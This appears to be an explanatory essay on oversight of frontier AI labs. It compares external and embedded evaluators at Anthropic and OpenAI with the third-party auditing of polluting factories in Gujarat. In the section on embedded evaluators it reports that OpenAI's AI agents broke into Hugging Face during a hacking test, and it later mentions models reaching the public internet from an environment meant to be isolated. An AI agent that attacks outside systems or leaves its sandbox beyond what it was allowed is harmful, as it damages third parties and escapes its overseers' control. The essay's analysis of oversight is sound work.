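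Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both of METR's 2026 reviews. It let METR publish them, including the finding that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, and asked for only one small rewording in the earlier one. It had also allowed METR to tell people throughout that a review was under way, which made the veto less useful for hiding bad news because people would have noticed a missing review.

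METR, which specialises in AI, said it lacked the expertise to examine closely whether automated AI research would give early warning of danger in biology or computer security. It did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR published a critique of Anthropic's later claims about Claude Mythos 5.1 that urged the company to develop new biological tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

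### Why being external is not enough

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories have had to commission a yearly outside audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

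Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the average fee was too low to cover a proper audit at most factories. Some auditors had apparently not taken all the measurements they reported. With Gujarat's environmental regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They kept the old audit system for half of the factories, chosen at random, and gave the rest a new one with four changes.

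1. Each factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of a re-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the re-checks showed that their reports were accurate.

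Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. For particulates (tiny particles in the air), 59% of factories exceeded the limit but standard audits reported only 7% doing so, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), so nearly nine in ten offenders passed. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false report, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories cut it most.

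Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not their client. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest people. A one-in-five chance of a re-check sounds small, but it adds up. If an auditor falsified ten readings and the checks were independent, the chance that at least one would be re-measured was

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

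The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. In Gujarat, the reports went to a regulator that could close factories, so an honest report had consequences. The regulator added random assignment to its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

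A lab that chooses its assessor can benefit even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors each have an independent 30% chance of missing a danger. A lab that hires one of them at random has a 30% chance of a reassuring report. If it can hire all three and publish only the report it likes best, the chance rises to

1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

A lab can also put pressure on an assessor that accepts no money, by refusing to give it the next model. METR's critical reviews are good evidence that it has resisted this pressure, but they are weaker evidence of how a newer assessor with no reputation and an expensive office would behave.

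An AI assessment would be harder to re-check than a measurement of smoke from a factory chimney. Two competent technicians can measure the same smoke and get nearly the same answer, but AI assessors disagree about which tests matter and what the results mean. A second team could at least rerun the first team's tests on the same version of the model, and a third party could choose which tests are repeated.

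### Evaluators inside the labs

A break-in in July 2026 strengthened the case for giving outsiders earlier access. OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. In August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own reports alongside OpenAI's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The public could compare OpenAI's account with two others, though outside investigators still needed the company's records to reconstruct what had happened.

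Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, and can see how a model develops, how the company responds to warnings and what its staff think. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

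The parties then had to agree on what evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both labs had sought significant control because they were concerned about trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more flexible. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work.

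Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require certain narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR doesn't share the team's work with colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

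Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest of its three levels of access, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The assessor best qualified to judge that chapter therefore has less freedom to publish than METR. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

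Anthropic also chose the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. It may do careful work, but if it displeases Anthropic, it could lose other business as well as its assessment fee.

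OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks like contract work, which may make models safer but gives the public less of an independent check.

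Apollo's six-person team will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

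Employees also have to feel able to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an evaluator working inside a lab will learn less if employees there are worried about their jobs.

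### Who pays, appoints and publishes

In late September, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force. The table compares it with the labs' new arrangements as they stood in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Who pays | Who appoints | Who publishes |
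|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Began in October | Non-profits use their own funds, under Anthropic's plan | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Early stage | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture, with more limited rights than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreement signed in November | OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, who may decline | OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redactions |
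| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Not settled | The company | Not settled |

The newest agreements have changed the rules on publication most and the way assessors are appointed least. In 2025 METR needed OpenAI's permission to publish, but by late 2026 both companies had accepted real limits on what they could suppress. Every AI assessor in the table was still invited by the lab it assesses, whereas the auditor in Gujarat did not need the factory's favour to get the job.

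The EU's code of practice has the same gap, because labs pick their own evaluators. Labs that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the lab has searched early and found nobody suitable.

Legislators have considered giving the state a larger role in overseeing assessors. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register can keep out unqualified or dishonest auditors, but a developer that can choose any auditor on it can still look for the most lenient one.

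A lab could give up some of that choice without waiting for a law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of each risk report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If the trust chose the reviewer and paid from a fund that managers could not cut, the reviewer would depend less on the people whose claims it was checking. A fund that several labs pay into, with an outside body assigning the assessors, would be closer to the system in Gujarat.

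### What assessors lack

Random assignment works best when there are many competent assessors, and the AI field has few. METR has reviewed OpenAI's methods and evaluated its models, has criticised Anthropic's risk reports, and now works inside both companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Seeing several companies helps an assessor notice when one is unusually careless.

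Sharing an assessor also means that one mistake can affect every lab, like the shared causes of failure in the reactor study. Suppose an assessor has a 10% chance of overlooking some kind of danger. If three labs used three independent assessors, the chance that all three would overlook it would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the labs all relied on the same organisation and method, it could be as high as 10%.

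The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks have teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. An embedded team can still do valuable work on a few specific claims, but it has to tell readers which claims it had no time to examine, because it can't certify those.

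People also move between labs and assessors. Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI's economics team to METR, and someone with his experience knows which records exist and what to ask for. But an assessor may also go easy on former colleagues or on a company where it would like to work next. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in it, which addresses only part of this conflict of interest. A waiting period before an assessor could join a lab it had examined would help, but it would also make assessment a less attractive career in a field that is already short of people.

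Outside testers can cause harm through their own errors. OpenAI reported that Irregular had misconfigured a hacking test, which let models reach the public internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Wider access for outsiders therefore requires better security on their side too.

In-house experts generally know the product better. During METR's review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. An in-house expert might have heard about the problem informally from the colleagues who ran the experiment.

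Embedding should narrow this gap, but mostly for risks that arise from how the models behave. The announced work at both labs concentrates on those risks and on weapons, and includes no stated role for checking claims about jobs or users' mental health. METR's embedded team also has no access to customer data, which protects privacy but excludes the private conversations and business records that such claims depend on. For its separate study of Claude usage data, METR had to use Anthropic's own tool. Third-party assessors still cannot see the evidence for most of what the labs' economists and clinicians conclude from user records.
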